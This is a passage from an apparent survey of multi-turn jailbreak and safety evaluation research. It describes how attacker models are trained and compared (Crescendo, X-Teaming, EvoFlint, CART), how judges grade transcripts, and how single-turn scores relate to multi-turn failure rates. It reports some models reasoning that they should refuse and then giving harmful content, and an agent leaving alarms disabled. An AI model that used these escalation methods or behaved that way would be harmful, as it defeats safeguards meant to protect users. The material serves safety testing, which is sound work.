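If the original reply scores 0.9, and removing turn 2 lowers the score to 0.2 while removing turn 3 leaves it unchanged, turn 2 gets a credit of 0.7 and turn 3 gets none. Across successful attacks of up to five turns, removing a single earlier turn prevented the failure in 47.1% of cases. In failed attacks, removing a turn changed the outcome only 5.9% of the time.

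The first two figures are rough because the new reply is another random sample, and the model may refuse the second time by chance. If either of two early messages would have been enough, deletion also gives both a credit of zero, because removing only one changes nothing.

He and colleagues then used the deletion scores to train attackers. When every turn received the same reward, the average success rate on three open models was 72.4%. Basing rewards on the deletion scores in successful conversations raised it to 77.5%. In failed conversations, they gave larger penalties to messages that were unusually harmful for that point in the conversation or had strayed from the goal, which raised the rate to 81.6%. An extra penalty for each refusal raised it to 85.0%. Fairer credit for early messages in successful attacks accounts for about five points of the nearly 13-point gain.

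Work on training ordinary agents suggests caution about concentrating the reward on particular turns. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent on simulated retail tasks, where a program checks the database at the end, and compared several ways of dividing the same reward over the same runs. The untrained agent scored 0.522 on a measure of partial success. Spreading the reward evenly over the turns raised the score to 0.563. Concentrating it on the turns that had visibly made progress lowered the score to 0.510, almost the same as concentrating it on random turns (0.513).

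The paper's explanation is that a successful run needed a chain of five to eight tool calls, but in 98% of runs the only visible progress was the final change to the database. Looking up the customer and the order was necessary but didn't change the database, so those steps got no credit. The experiment covered a single training update on a fairly small model.

The two results are compatible because He and colleagues test each earlier turn separately, so several turns can earn credit, and they concentrate only part of the reward. The attack result would be more convincing with a control that Zhou and colleagues recommend, which gives the same uneven credits to randomly chosen turns. This would show whether the gain comes from picking the right messages.

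### Comparing attackers on equal terms

To compare attackers with the same budgets and judges, Zhang, Wei and colleagues rebuilt five methods from interchangeable parts: a judge, a high-level strategy, a message writer, a way of rewording failed messages, and a control rule. They ran each method on 159 harmful requests with its original settings and up to 50 exchanges per request. They then ran it with at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Separately, they counted an attack as successful only if three judges agreed. The results against GPT-5 were:

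| Method | Original budget and judge | Small budget | Three judges agree | Small budget and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 46% | 21% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71% | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 32% | 38% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 19% | 18% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, and Foot-in-the-Door falls from second place to last. The budget matters most for methods that restart or switch strategy often, since much of their success came from having more tries. Foot-in-the-Door hardly needs the larger budget, but its original judge was far more lenient than the others. Requiring three judges to agree will reject some real failures, so the last column is better for ranking the methods than for estimating how vulnerable GPT-5 is.

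The researchers also tested whether an attacker needs many different strategies. X-Teaming uses a new strategy from a prepared list for each attempt. They compared it with repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy at a high randomness setting, using X-Teaming's rewording and control rules for both. Crescendo reached a high success rate within a few attempts, while X-Teaming improved more slowly and eventually reached a similar level. X-Teaming's opening messages were somewhat more varied, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers averaged over all turns. A tester should therefore try repeating one strategy before crediting a success to a more elaborate search. Variety may still help, since Crescendo's message writer was also the stronger one in the earlier tests.

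Combining Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rewording and control rules produced a stronger attacker than either original on 19 of 21 models. Crescendo alone did better on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. This test used only one judge, though it was the strictest of the three.

### Looking for many different failures

An attacker that maximises its success rate has no incentive to look for other kinds of failure after it finds one. *EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) rewards variety directly. It keeps an archive of conversation plans, each a sequence of phases with an objective and a number of turns. A model changes existing plans, combines parts of two plans, or invents new ones. An attacker then uses each plan to hold conversations of up to ten turns.

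Each plan is scored on the share of its trials that succeed and on how harmful its worst reply was across all turns of all trials. A plan that never succeeds but gets a partly harmful reply ranks above one that gets only refusals, so the search can build on plans that came close. Plans also compete on novelty for a place in the archive. The system measures novelty by how far a plan's description is from those of similar plans, so a near copy of an existing plan is unlikely to stay.

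After five rounds against GPT-4o, the archive held 39 plans across six categories of harm. EvoFlint succeeded on an average of 72.1% of goals across four target models, compared with 44.0% for X-Teaming. Each rival ran with its default settings, and X-Teaming had finished only 94 of the 159 goals against Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the researchers stopped. Given the *MT-JailBench* results, this gap is hard to interpret because the budgets were unequal and there was only one judge.

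The breakdown by category is more informative for a developer. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacker succeeded on 36% of goals overall, but on 91% of those about computer intrusion and none of those about chemical and biological weapons. Against GPT-5.4, it succeeded on 88% of the intrusion goals and 47% of the chemical and biological ones. A longer search might still find chemical and biological failures in Claude.

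The search can also learn from one test to the next. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, at Microsoft Research, have each result influence which kind of risk the next test covers. For a category r with n_r tests and f_r failures so far, the system draws a random number

θ_r ~ Beta(f_r + 1, n_r − f_r + 1)

and usually tests a category with the highest draw. This method is called Thompson sampling. The Beta distribution describes which failure rates are plausible given the results. After 4 failures in 10 tests, the draws centre on about 42%. After 20 tests without a failure, they average about 5%, and for an untested category every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The system therefore returns often to known weak spots and still explores areas it knows little about.

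In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every category once and found no weaknesses. The thirteenth found one, and 58 of the 87 tests after the first 12 went to the two weakest categories. On all three collections of test cases, this approach found more failures than sending the original cases unchanged, for every model with a baseline. The difference was largest for agents with simulated tools, where the unchanged cases found almost no failures. The text-only tests were single exchanges, so in them the system looked ahead across tests rather than within a conversation.

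The researchers left a comparison with randomly varied tests for later work, so some of the gain may come from having a strong model write new tests, regardless of how the topics are chosen.

The choice of test writer affects how often tests produce failures. The researchers kept Kimi K2.6 as the target model and tried every pairing of seven models as test writer and judge. GPT-5.5's tests produced failures 58% of the time on average, compared with 13% to 26% for the other six writers. The choice of writer accounted for 73.9% of the variation between pairings and the choice of judge for 5.6%. The judge could still change a result greatly. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, the measured failure rate was 28% with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge and 77% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each pairing had only one run, and the two judges scored different replies because each judge's verdicts steered the later tests.

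## How is a failure spread over a transcript recognised?

An automated attacker learns from its judge's scores, so it will abandon any line of conversation that leads to a failure the judge misses. The test then records the model as safe against the attacker's goal. A judge may grade only the last reply, grade every reply, or give one verdict on the whole transcript. Changing how much the judge reads, or swapping one judge for another, can move the measured failure rate by tens of percentage points.

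### Grading the last reply

Grading only the last reply, or the final state of an agent's files, takes little work and is often sufficient when only the result matters, but it misses harm done midway. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 scripted three-turn conversations. In each, a user with a serious condition, such as a worsening wound infection, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and keeps asking about medicines. A reply counted as unsafe if it moved that plan forward, for example by confirming a drug or giving a dose, even if it included a warning.

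Of the 4,000 conversations, 53.1% ended with an unsafe reply, but 71.6% contained one somewhere. In 495 conversations, the second reply was unsafe and the third was safe, but a user who learned a dose from the second reply would still know it. The gap was proportionally widest for Grok 4.3, which gave an unsafe last reply in 12.0% of conversations and an unsafe reply somewhere in 35.6%.

A final score also leaves out when a model gave way and how it was reasoning at the time. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026) graded every turn of 450 conversations, each 15 turns long. One small model tried to persuade three small reasoning models to give out dangerous technical knowledge, and three judge models labelled the targets' private reasoning and visible replies separately. In 10% to 14% of its turns, one of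 the targets, Qwen-4B-Thinking, reasoned safely, often noting that it should refuse, and then gave the harmful content anyway. It could then repeat the unsafe reply for the rest of the conversation.

Kasu and colleagues argue that a model which settles on an unsafe position early can have the same final refusal rate as a well-behaved one. This is true when the model's reasoning is unsafe but its reply is safe, which they found in 29% to 53% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's turns. If the model is still repeating a harmful reply at turn 15, a test of the final reply would detect the failure but not show when it began. The percentages pool all the turns, so they don't show how often models settle early. The judges were also small open models, and reasoning that explores a harmful request isn't necessarily a plan to carry it out.

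### Grading every reply

A judge that grades each reply also needs the conversation history. Jamil and Schmitt gave theirs the conversation up to that point, because a question about the usual dose of an antibiotic would be harmless from a student but was dangerous from their user. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether models notice when a request conflicts with something earlier in the conversation, including conflicts that depend on how much time has passed. For example, a user might mention taking a sleeping tablet and, half an hour later, ask for the quickest drive to the airport. Good directions would look like a perfect reply to a judge that saw only the last message. Across 13 models, 30.5% of replies caught the conflict, and most of the others competently answered the question without addressing it. Claude Opus 5 caught 84.9% and GPT-4o mini 0.1%. Models that overlook such conflicts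 when talking to a user may well overlook them when judging.

Even with the history, a reviewer may find no bad step, because the failure can be a step the agent left out. For example, an agent might switch off a server's alarms for maintenance, do the work correctly and move on to its next job without switching them back on.

Ordinary code can catch a failure spread over a transcript when the tester can write the rule down. The code records what the run has committed to and compares each new step with that record, as Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor did for access to private data. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* applies the idea to puzzles whose constraints arrive over several turns. Its checks distinguish two failures that a single accuracy score combines, a record that comes to contradict itself and an answer that breaks an earlier commitment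 while the record is still consistent.

Grading every reply gives a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of good replies will flag at least one reply in 55% of flawless 40-turn conversations, by the same arithmetic as for the pharmacy chatbot.

Many correctly flagged steps do no lasting damage. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark every error in 50 failed agent runs. They found 381 errors, including one decisive error per run. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 62%, 31% lasted to the end, and 7% remained but had no effect. A tester who cares only about the result can ignore a repaired mistake, but it often still matters for safety, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

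### One verdict on the whole run

A judge that reads the whole trajectory could in principle catch all of these failures. Rahman and colleagues tested six strong models as judges by asking whether each of 1,423 of their 2,518 agent runs contained a mistake. On programming runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failed runs, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the sound ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the sound runs but missed 68% of the failed ones.

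Rahman and colleagues conclude that telling whether a run failed is much easier than locating the mistake. They cite F1 scores of up to 88%. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that were right. The 88% comes from computer-use runs, three quarters of which had failed, so flagging every run would score about 86%. On programming runs, the best judge scored 70% and flagging every run would score 68%. The best judge clearly beat flagging every run only on the short bioinformatics runs, where it scored 80% against 54%.

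### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Asking a judge where a run went wrong, as well as whether it failed, tests whether the judge understood the failure and gives the developer something to fix. Rahman and colleagues had two people read each run and mark the first decision that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from a solution. Qi, Yin and colleagues marked the earliest error responsible for the failure in each of 486 failed runs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, did much the same for 1,140 failed runs, in which a median of 48 steps followed the decisive one.

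| Runs | Average steps | Human agreement on the step | Steps located exactly by the best directly prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, bioinformatics | 10 | κ = 0.73 (all their runs) | 63.2% |
| Rahman and colleagues, programming | 28 | κ = 0.73 (all their runs) | 26.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | 33 | κ = 0.73 (all their runs) | 32.3% |
| Qi, Yin and colleagues, customer service | 29 | κ = 0.91 | 52.5% |
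| Qi, Yin and colleagues, programming | 120 | κ = 0.67 | 17.4% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues, mixed tasks | 156 | same step in 40.3% of pairs | 7.6% |

The tasks differ in more than length, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues used only one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on their full set. But Rahman and colleagues also found larger errors on longer runs within each kind of task, so length probably matters in itself. A random guess in a 28-step run would be right about 4% of the time, so the judges do far better than chance. On programming runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step 21.9% of the time and a step within three of it 48.7% of the time, which is close enough to help a person reading the log.

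Specialised methods do somewhat better. Zhang, Feng and colleagues first pick out suspicious steps and then check whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction, which raised exact matches to 24.1%. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on their human labels, and it located mistakes better than judges many times its size. Using Scout to choose among several attempts by an agent at the same terminal task raised the success rate from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%.

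Failures spread over a transcript are hard to recognise partly because people disagree about which step counts as the failure. Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe a travel-planning agent that, at step 73, mistakes a nightly room price for the price of two nights. A later check corrects the food budget but not the room cost. The decisive error is at step 73, yet the agent could have fixed it at any point before it handed over the plan. Some benchmarks label the earliest decisive error and others label the point at which failure becomes inevitable, so their scores aren't interchangeable. *CatchBench* (2026) adds that a run may contain other poor steps than the one marked decisive.

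Zhang, Feng and colleagues had graduate students in computer science annotate the runs. Two annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of 310 comparisons and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Two experts then settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs because their labels remained doubtful. A careful student might match the final labels more than 40% of the time, but it is unrealistic to expect a judge to match all of them.

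People agree much better on whether something went wrong when the conversation is short. Two physicians labelled 400 of Jamil and Schmitt's three-turn conversations. They gave the same label to 92.2% of replies and agreed on whether the conversation contained an unsafe reply in 97.0% of conversations. The automated judge, GPT-4o, found an unsafe reply in 264 of these conversations, compared with 282 in the physicians' final labels.

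### Does the judge name the right turn?

Human labels are slow to collect and uncertain, so *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations whose flaws are known in advance. GPT-5.5 writes two conversations about the same document and puts a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. For example, the assistant might break an instruction that the user gave several turns earlier, or answer an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. A judge gets credit only if it picks the worse conversation, names the flawed turn and identifies the type of flaw.

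The researchers tested 21 judges on 652 pairs and rated judges and pairs on a single scale, where a judge rated 400 points above a pair has ten-to-one odds of a fully correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 1959, and GPT-OSS-20B lowest, at 762. Pairs with a missing clarification were the hardest, with a median rating of 1525. On a pair of that difficulty, Gemini would be fully right about 92% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B about 1%. Weak judges tended to label every flaw as evasion.

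GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge of conversations it had written. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. This is a good reason to use different models to write the test conversations and to judge them.

The researchers checked the flaws in 120 pairs by hand and found 17 pairs mislabelled or ambiguous. They removed those and the hardest 5% of all pairs, where such errors were concentrated. Their judges also compared two conversations, whereas an ordinary test supplies only one. Scoring conversations one at a time produced a similar but not identical ranking (a correlation of 0.81 on 100 pairs). The flaws concern the quality of answers about documents, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a judge will notice a harmful reply.

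### Detectors that count turns

Most automated attacks stop as soon as the judge reports a success and otherwise continue to a turn limit. Successful attacks are therefore shorter than failed ones, and a detector can use length alone to tell them apart. *PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) measured the effect on 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models, with a limit of eight turns. The 70% that succeeded took 3.3 turns on average, and the rest ran to the limit.

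The researchers wanted to predict an attack's outcome from the shape of the conversation. They converted each message into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then computed features such as the total distance travelled from message to message. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.991, meaning it had a 99.1% chance of ranking a random successful attack above a random failed one, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the number of turns from the features made no difference, because the total distance grows with every message and carries the same information. A rule that predicted success for every conversation shorter than eight turns would do about as well, since it would be wrong only about attacks that succeeded on the eighth turn.

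Ozmen and Majumdar then kept the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns and cut each to its first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that about 95% of the original signal came from conversation length. With only the first two turns, the AUROC was still 0.61, so some early signal remains.

Only about one in eight of the successful attacks lasted long enough to stay in this comparison, so it provides little evidence about quick ones. Both groups consist entirely of attacks, so the detector hasn't learned to tell an attack from an ordinary conversation. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results with and without equalising conversation lengths. A language-model judge could also use length as a cue if a tester checked it against transcripts that stop at success.

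### Measures for a whole trajectory

A single pass rate hides most of these differences. The simplest addition is the share of runs with at least one violation, such as the broken constraints that Qi, Li and colleagues want testers to report. It is calculated like an attack success rate, but over runs instead of goals. The share rises with the length of the test, so testers need to report the turn or step limit with it. A separate count of violations that the model later corrected shows whether it recovers or persists.

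The step of the first violation adds the timing. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *SaFeR-Steer* uses for conversations, turns the hazard at each step into the share of runs still free of violations, and it allows for runs of unequal length. If n_t runs are still going at step t and d_t of them have their first violation there, the share that would get past step t without one is

S(t) = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t)

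Suppose 10 of 100 agents break a rule in their first 20 steps, and 30 others finish their task at step 20. Of the remaining 60, 6 break a rule in the next 20 steps. The risk was 10% in each stretch, so an estimated 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of agents would complete 40 steps without breaking a rule. Dividing the 16 violations by 100 would give 84% instead, because it treats the 30 finished runs as if they had been tested for all 40 steps. The 81% estimate assumes that those 30 would have run the same risk as the others, which may be wrong if they had easier tasks.

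*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* compares models by the area under this curve, which is the average number of steps before the first failure, counting a run that never fails as lasting to the step limit. If three 20-step runs fail after 4 steps, after 10 steps and never, the average is about 11.

The starting point and the threshold for failure both affect such figures. *Time-To-Inconsistency* keeps only conversations whose first answer was correct, so wrong first answers need a separate figure. *SaFeR-Steer* counts a failure when a safety score on a scale from −3 to 3 falls below 2, and its comparison between models held when the researchers moved the threshold. Rewinding also affects the figures. Ozmen and Majumdar's attacker could discard up to two exchanges, so a success recorded at turn 3 may have taken five exchanges. The number of calls to the target model therefore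 belongs beside the turn number.

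## Do single-turn tests predict behaviour over many turns?

Long conversations cost more to run than single messages, and their transcripts are harder to judge, so developers would save a lot of money and work if a model's single-turn score predicted how it behaves at turn 20. The score might predict how often the model fails in conversation, so that a 3% failure rate on single messages implies some known, larger rate across conversations. Or it might predict only which of two models is safer in conversation. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the failure rate, while a company choosing between two chatbots needs only the ranking.

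### From one message to many

By 2024, several published jailbreak defences had cut the success rates of automated single-turn attacks to single digits. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested whether those defences would hold against people attacking over multiple turns. Experienced testers attacked four defended versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B through an ordinary chat window. Up to three testers tried each harmful request, working independently for at most 30 minutes each.

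The testers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 requests against CYGNET, a defence whose developers had reported a success rate of zero for every attack they tried. Against the other three defences, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than the combined rate for six automated attacks, which counted a request as broken if any of the six worked. The team published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 user messages, an average of about 5.4 each.

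This comparison changed two things at once, using people instead of programs and conversations instead of single prompts. Li, Han and colleagues urge caution for this reason and leave testing people limited to one message for later work. They found that 91.62% of the successful attacks on the 240 requests took more than one turn. But the testers could use as many turns as they liked, so some of those conversations may have contained messages that the attack didn't need.

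Two years later, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the technology company Cisco, reported both kinds of test on 15 commercial models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapted its messages to the model's replies. The attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% on single prompts to 24.68% over many turns, and the rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Five Claude models had about the same single-prompt rates as GPT-5.4, between 2.19% and 3.64%, but their multi-turn rates were well below its rate, between 11.16% and 16.20%.

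By contrast, Amazon's three Nova models failed less often on multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite failed on 34.05% of the single prompts but only 7.89% of the multi-turn attacks, the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models.

Cisco sells a security product for AI systems, Cisco AI Defense, so it benefits commercially from a finding that no model is safe over many turns. Its summary of the study concludes that protection has to move outside the model. Cisco also wrote the prompts, choosing some because they had high success rates, and Conley and Chang used the existing success labels without rechecking them. The large differences between models are probably real, but the exact percentages depend heavily on Cisco's choice of prompts.

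Single-turn scores can still partly predict how models rank over many turns. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) scores models on single requests and on continuing conversations about risks to teenagers. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.732, so roughly three out of four pairs of models come out in the same order on both. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third place on single requests to eighth in conversation, and GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first.

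### Conversations about self-harm

Most users aren't trying to break a model, and Anthropic's tests of how Claude responds to people who mention suicide or self-harm are closer to ordinary use. On single messages that showed clear risk, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, and its predecessor Opus 4.1 did so 97.2% of the time. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time and Opus 4.1 56%. When the models had to take over real conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly, the figures were 91% and 36%.

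The two models had nearly equal single-turn pass rates, but their failure rates are more informative. Opus 4.1 failed twice as often as Opus 4.5 on single messages (2.8% against 1.4%) and about three times as often in conversation (44% against 14%). The single-turn test therefore ranked the models correctly and roughly indicated the ratio of their failure rates, but it did not show that Opus 4.1 would respond badly in almost half of the longer conversations.

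The single-turn test did not help in comparing Opus 4.5 with the smaller Sonnet 4.5, which scored very slightly higher on single messages (98.7%) but clearly lower in conversation (78%). When models score this close to 100%, a single-turn test can hardly be used to rank them. Reliably distinguishing a failure rate of 1.4% from one of 1.3% would take roughly 200,000 prompts per model.

Some of the drop between the two tests comes from the multi-turn test's stricter standard. That test also checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers help without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. A model could respond safely to every message and still lose marks for never asking what the user meant. The multi-turn scenarios also vary in severity, whereas the single-turn figures cover only messages with clear risk.

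The 2026 system cards for Claude, which are documents published with each new model, also report single-turn and multi-turn tests separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 over many turns. In this case, a tester who relied on single-turn results would have wrongly expected a decline over many turns.

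In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests and multi-turn behaviour in line with the earlier Opus 4.8. But in some conversations about reducing harm, Opus 5's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable. Two models can have the same multi-turn pass rate and still give users quite different amounts of risky detail.

The cards also give reason for caution when comparing scores from different set-ups. The safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in both kinds of test. In June, Anthropic found that its new models had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with the problem by updating the same system prompt. If only one of two tests includes those instructions, a difference in scores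 could come from the instructions rather than the number of turns.

### Are more turns only more tries?

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still doubt that conversation adds anything special. An attacker with ten turns has ten chances to get a harmful reply, so a higher success rate is what anyone should expect. By the retry formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N, about ten independent tries at 2.74% would bring GPT-5.4 to 24.68%. The same calculation for other models gives very different numbers of tries:

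| Test | Model | Failures on single messages | Failures over many turns | Independent tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's attacks | GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Cisco's attacks | Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Cisco's attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| Cisco's attacks | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
| Cisco's attacks | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
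| Cisco's attacks | Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 0.2 |
| Self-harm conversations | Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.8% | 44% | 20 |
| Self-harm conversations | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% | 22% | 19 |
| Self-harm conversations | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4% | 14% | 11 |

If extra turns were only extra tries, the number of single-turn tries needed to match the multi-turn failure rate would be about the same for every model in a test, because the testers treated them alike. In Cisco's test, that number ranges from 2 to 10 for the models that did worse over many turns. For Nova 2 Lite it is a fifth of a try, which is impossible because trying again can't make a failure less likely.

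The comparison is crude, however, because Cisco used different prompts for the two parts, and they probably differed in difficulty. The single prompts used ready-made tricks such as impersonation and paraphrase, while the multi-turn attacks used strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation. The Nova models may simply be weak against the ready-made tricks. GPT-5.4 may have resisted them because it saw them in training, in which case its 2.74% is a poor guide to its chance of failing at any given turn of a conversation.

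It also isn't clear what counts as one try. Conley and Chang report the share of attacks that succeed, and their 1,456 conversations contained about 4.8 attacks each. If an attack is a single exchange, the 24.68% success rate is already per try, and extra tries explain none of the increase. If an attack is a longer attempt, extra tries could explain much of it.

Even on the sceptic's assumptions, ten tries is a minimum, because the formula treats every prompt as equally likely to succeed. If instead 55 of the 2,006 single prompts always worked on GPT-5.4 and the rest never did, the success rate would stay at 2.74% however many tries each prompt got. Real prompts fall somewhere between these extremes, so repeating the same ones would take more than ten tries to reach 24.68%.

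A better check is to measure how the risk changes from turn to turn. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a model play a persistent attacker against three open-weight models, and a classifier labelled every reply. The share of safe replies was 85–100% at the first turn, depending on the model and the request. It fell to 38–61% by a depth of 11 turns and to 15–44% by a depth of 101. If each turn were an independent try with the same chance of success, that share would stay the same, so the number of tries alone can't explain the fall. Most of the fall came in roughly the first ten turns, but a test that stopped there would have missed the rest.

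The cause isn't necessarily a change in the target model. The attacker reads the earlier replies and may write better messages in response, and a model that has complied once may keep repeating itself, as Kasu and colleagues saw in their 15-turn conversations. The experiment also used only two harmful requests, too few to show how common the pattern is.

Extra tries also help some attack methods more than others. In the small-budget comparison by Zhang, Wei and colleagues, Crescendo kept nearly all of its success against all four target models. That success must come from something other than extra tries, perhaps from building on the replies it gets.

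### What the earlier messages contribute

An attacker can gain from a long conversation even if the history does nothing to the target model. Each reply gives a clue about what to ask next, and the message that finally works might also have worked as an opening message if the attacker had thought of it. To separate these possibilities, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took attacks that had succeeded and removed the earliest messages. They sent the remaining ones, unchanged, in a new conversation, and the target model wrote new replies. If v is the harm score that the original attack reached and v_k is the score when only the last k messages remain, the effective horizon is

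H = min { k : v_k ≥ v − ε }

Here ε is the largest drop in score that still counts as the same result. If the last two messages of a five-turn attack are enough to get the same result, the effective horizon H is 2, and its ratio to the full length is 0.4.

Across 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, an average of about half of the attacker's messages (a ratio of 0.51) were enough to get the same result. In two-turn attacks, the ratio is 0.5 if the final message alone is enough and 1 if both messages are needed. The average was 0.73 for X-Teaming and 0.68 for TROJail, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, so the final message alone was enough in about 54% and 64% of cases, respectively. A single-turn test that happened to contain the right message would have caught those failures, but the multi-turn search was useful for finding that message.

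Wei and colleagues point out that the removed messages may still have been necessary for finding the rest. Their measure probably also makes horizons look somewhat shorter than they are. Each shortened version gets a fresh random reply, and the horizon is defined by the shortest version that works, so a single chance success can shorten it. They note that repeated replays would give more robust estimates. Their results are consistent with He and colleagues' deletion experiment, since both suggest that the earlier turns matter in some attacks and not in others.

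Some multi-turn attacks also work as well when a tester condenses them into one prompt, according to *M2S* (2025).

Earlier messages can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues gave failed five-turn attacks five more turns. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming had succeeded on 13.8% of requests after the first five turns. Continuing the failed conversations raised the success rate to 22.0%. Going back to the highest-scoring turn and keeping everything before it raised the rate to 25.1%, while keeping only the messages needed to reach that turn raised it to 33.9%. Finding the shorter history takes extra calls to the target model, and these extra tries may account for part of the last gain. The pattern still fits the earlier evidence that a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, including its refusals.

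Other experiments suggest that the conversation history itself has an effect. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) describes models that look robust when tested with isolated prompts but collapse quickly and reproducibly in structured conversations, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. *MultiBreak* (2026) used the same harmful goals for single prompts and for conversations of two to six turns, and found that the conversations succeeded more often. Using the same goals removes one difference between the tests, but a separate program wrote the single prompts, so the gap may partly reflect how the attacks were written.

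A cleaner comparison presents the same attack either in one message or spread over several. *George Ingebretsen's Shortform*, a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong, summarises a paper that did this. Splitting the attack changed which models and safety filters were vulnerable, and resisting either version didn't imply resisting the other. The number of turns can therefore matter even when the attack stays the same, but more turns don't always help the attacker.

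*CompanionSafe* (2026) tests chatbots that play a friend or partner, and its design could separate these effects in simulated use. A model plays the user and applies pressure on a chosen safety issue, and the chatbot isn't told the test's purpose. The test runs the same 1,300 cases from scratch at one, three, five and seven turns, so the difficulty of the cases stays constant. A higher failure rate at seven turns wouldn't by itself prove that history matters, because a seven-turn dialogue has seven chances to go wrong. But the judge also records which replies were unsafe, so a tester can work out whether the risk per turn rises.

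### Attacks, ordinary conversations and agent runs

A model that is weak against single-message attacks is also weak over many turns, because an attacker can always open a conversation with the best single prompt. Nova 2 Lite's low multi-turn attack success rate therefore means that Cisco's multi-turn attacks did not exploit a weakness that Cisco's single prompts had already found. A low single-turn rate is much less reassuring, because GPT-5.4 and five Claude models had similar rates on single prompts but different rates over many turns.

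Part of that gap comes from search effort. A tester could narrow it by trying each goal many times in single-turn tests and by including messages that worked late in earlier conversations. The evidence doesn't allow a good estimate of how much of the gap would remain. Even if half the messages in a typical five-turn attack are redundant, the attack would still take two or three turns.

In ordinary conversation, nobody is searching for a weakness, so extra tries only add chances for a mistake. Single-turn tests work well for errors of that kind, such as the pharmacy chatbot's wrong doses. They also seem to give a fair idea of which models are better, judging by the adolescent safety scores and the two Opus models, though the ranking is least reliable near the top, where single-turn scores bunch together. They are poor at predicting how often a conversation will go wrong. The models Laban and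 colleagues tested performed 39% worse on harmless tasks when the same information arrived over several turns. A tester can't safely apply a standard correction either, because the images experiment in *Talked Out of the Truth* found less sycophancy over several turns than in one message.

Matched comparisons are scarcer for agent runs, and it is less clear what the single-turn test would be. The usual substitute is to ask an agent to do something harmful and count refusals. Conley and Chang cite STING, an agent test in which harmful plans unfold step by step with adaptive follow-up messages, as evidence that multi-turn tests reveal misuse that single-turn benchmarks miss.

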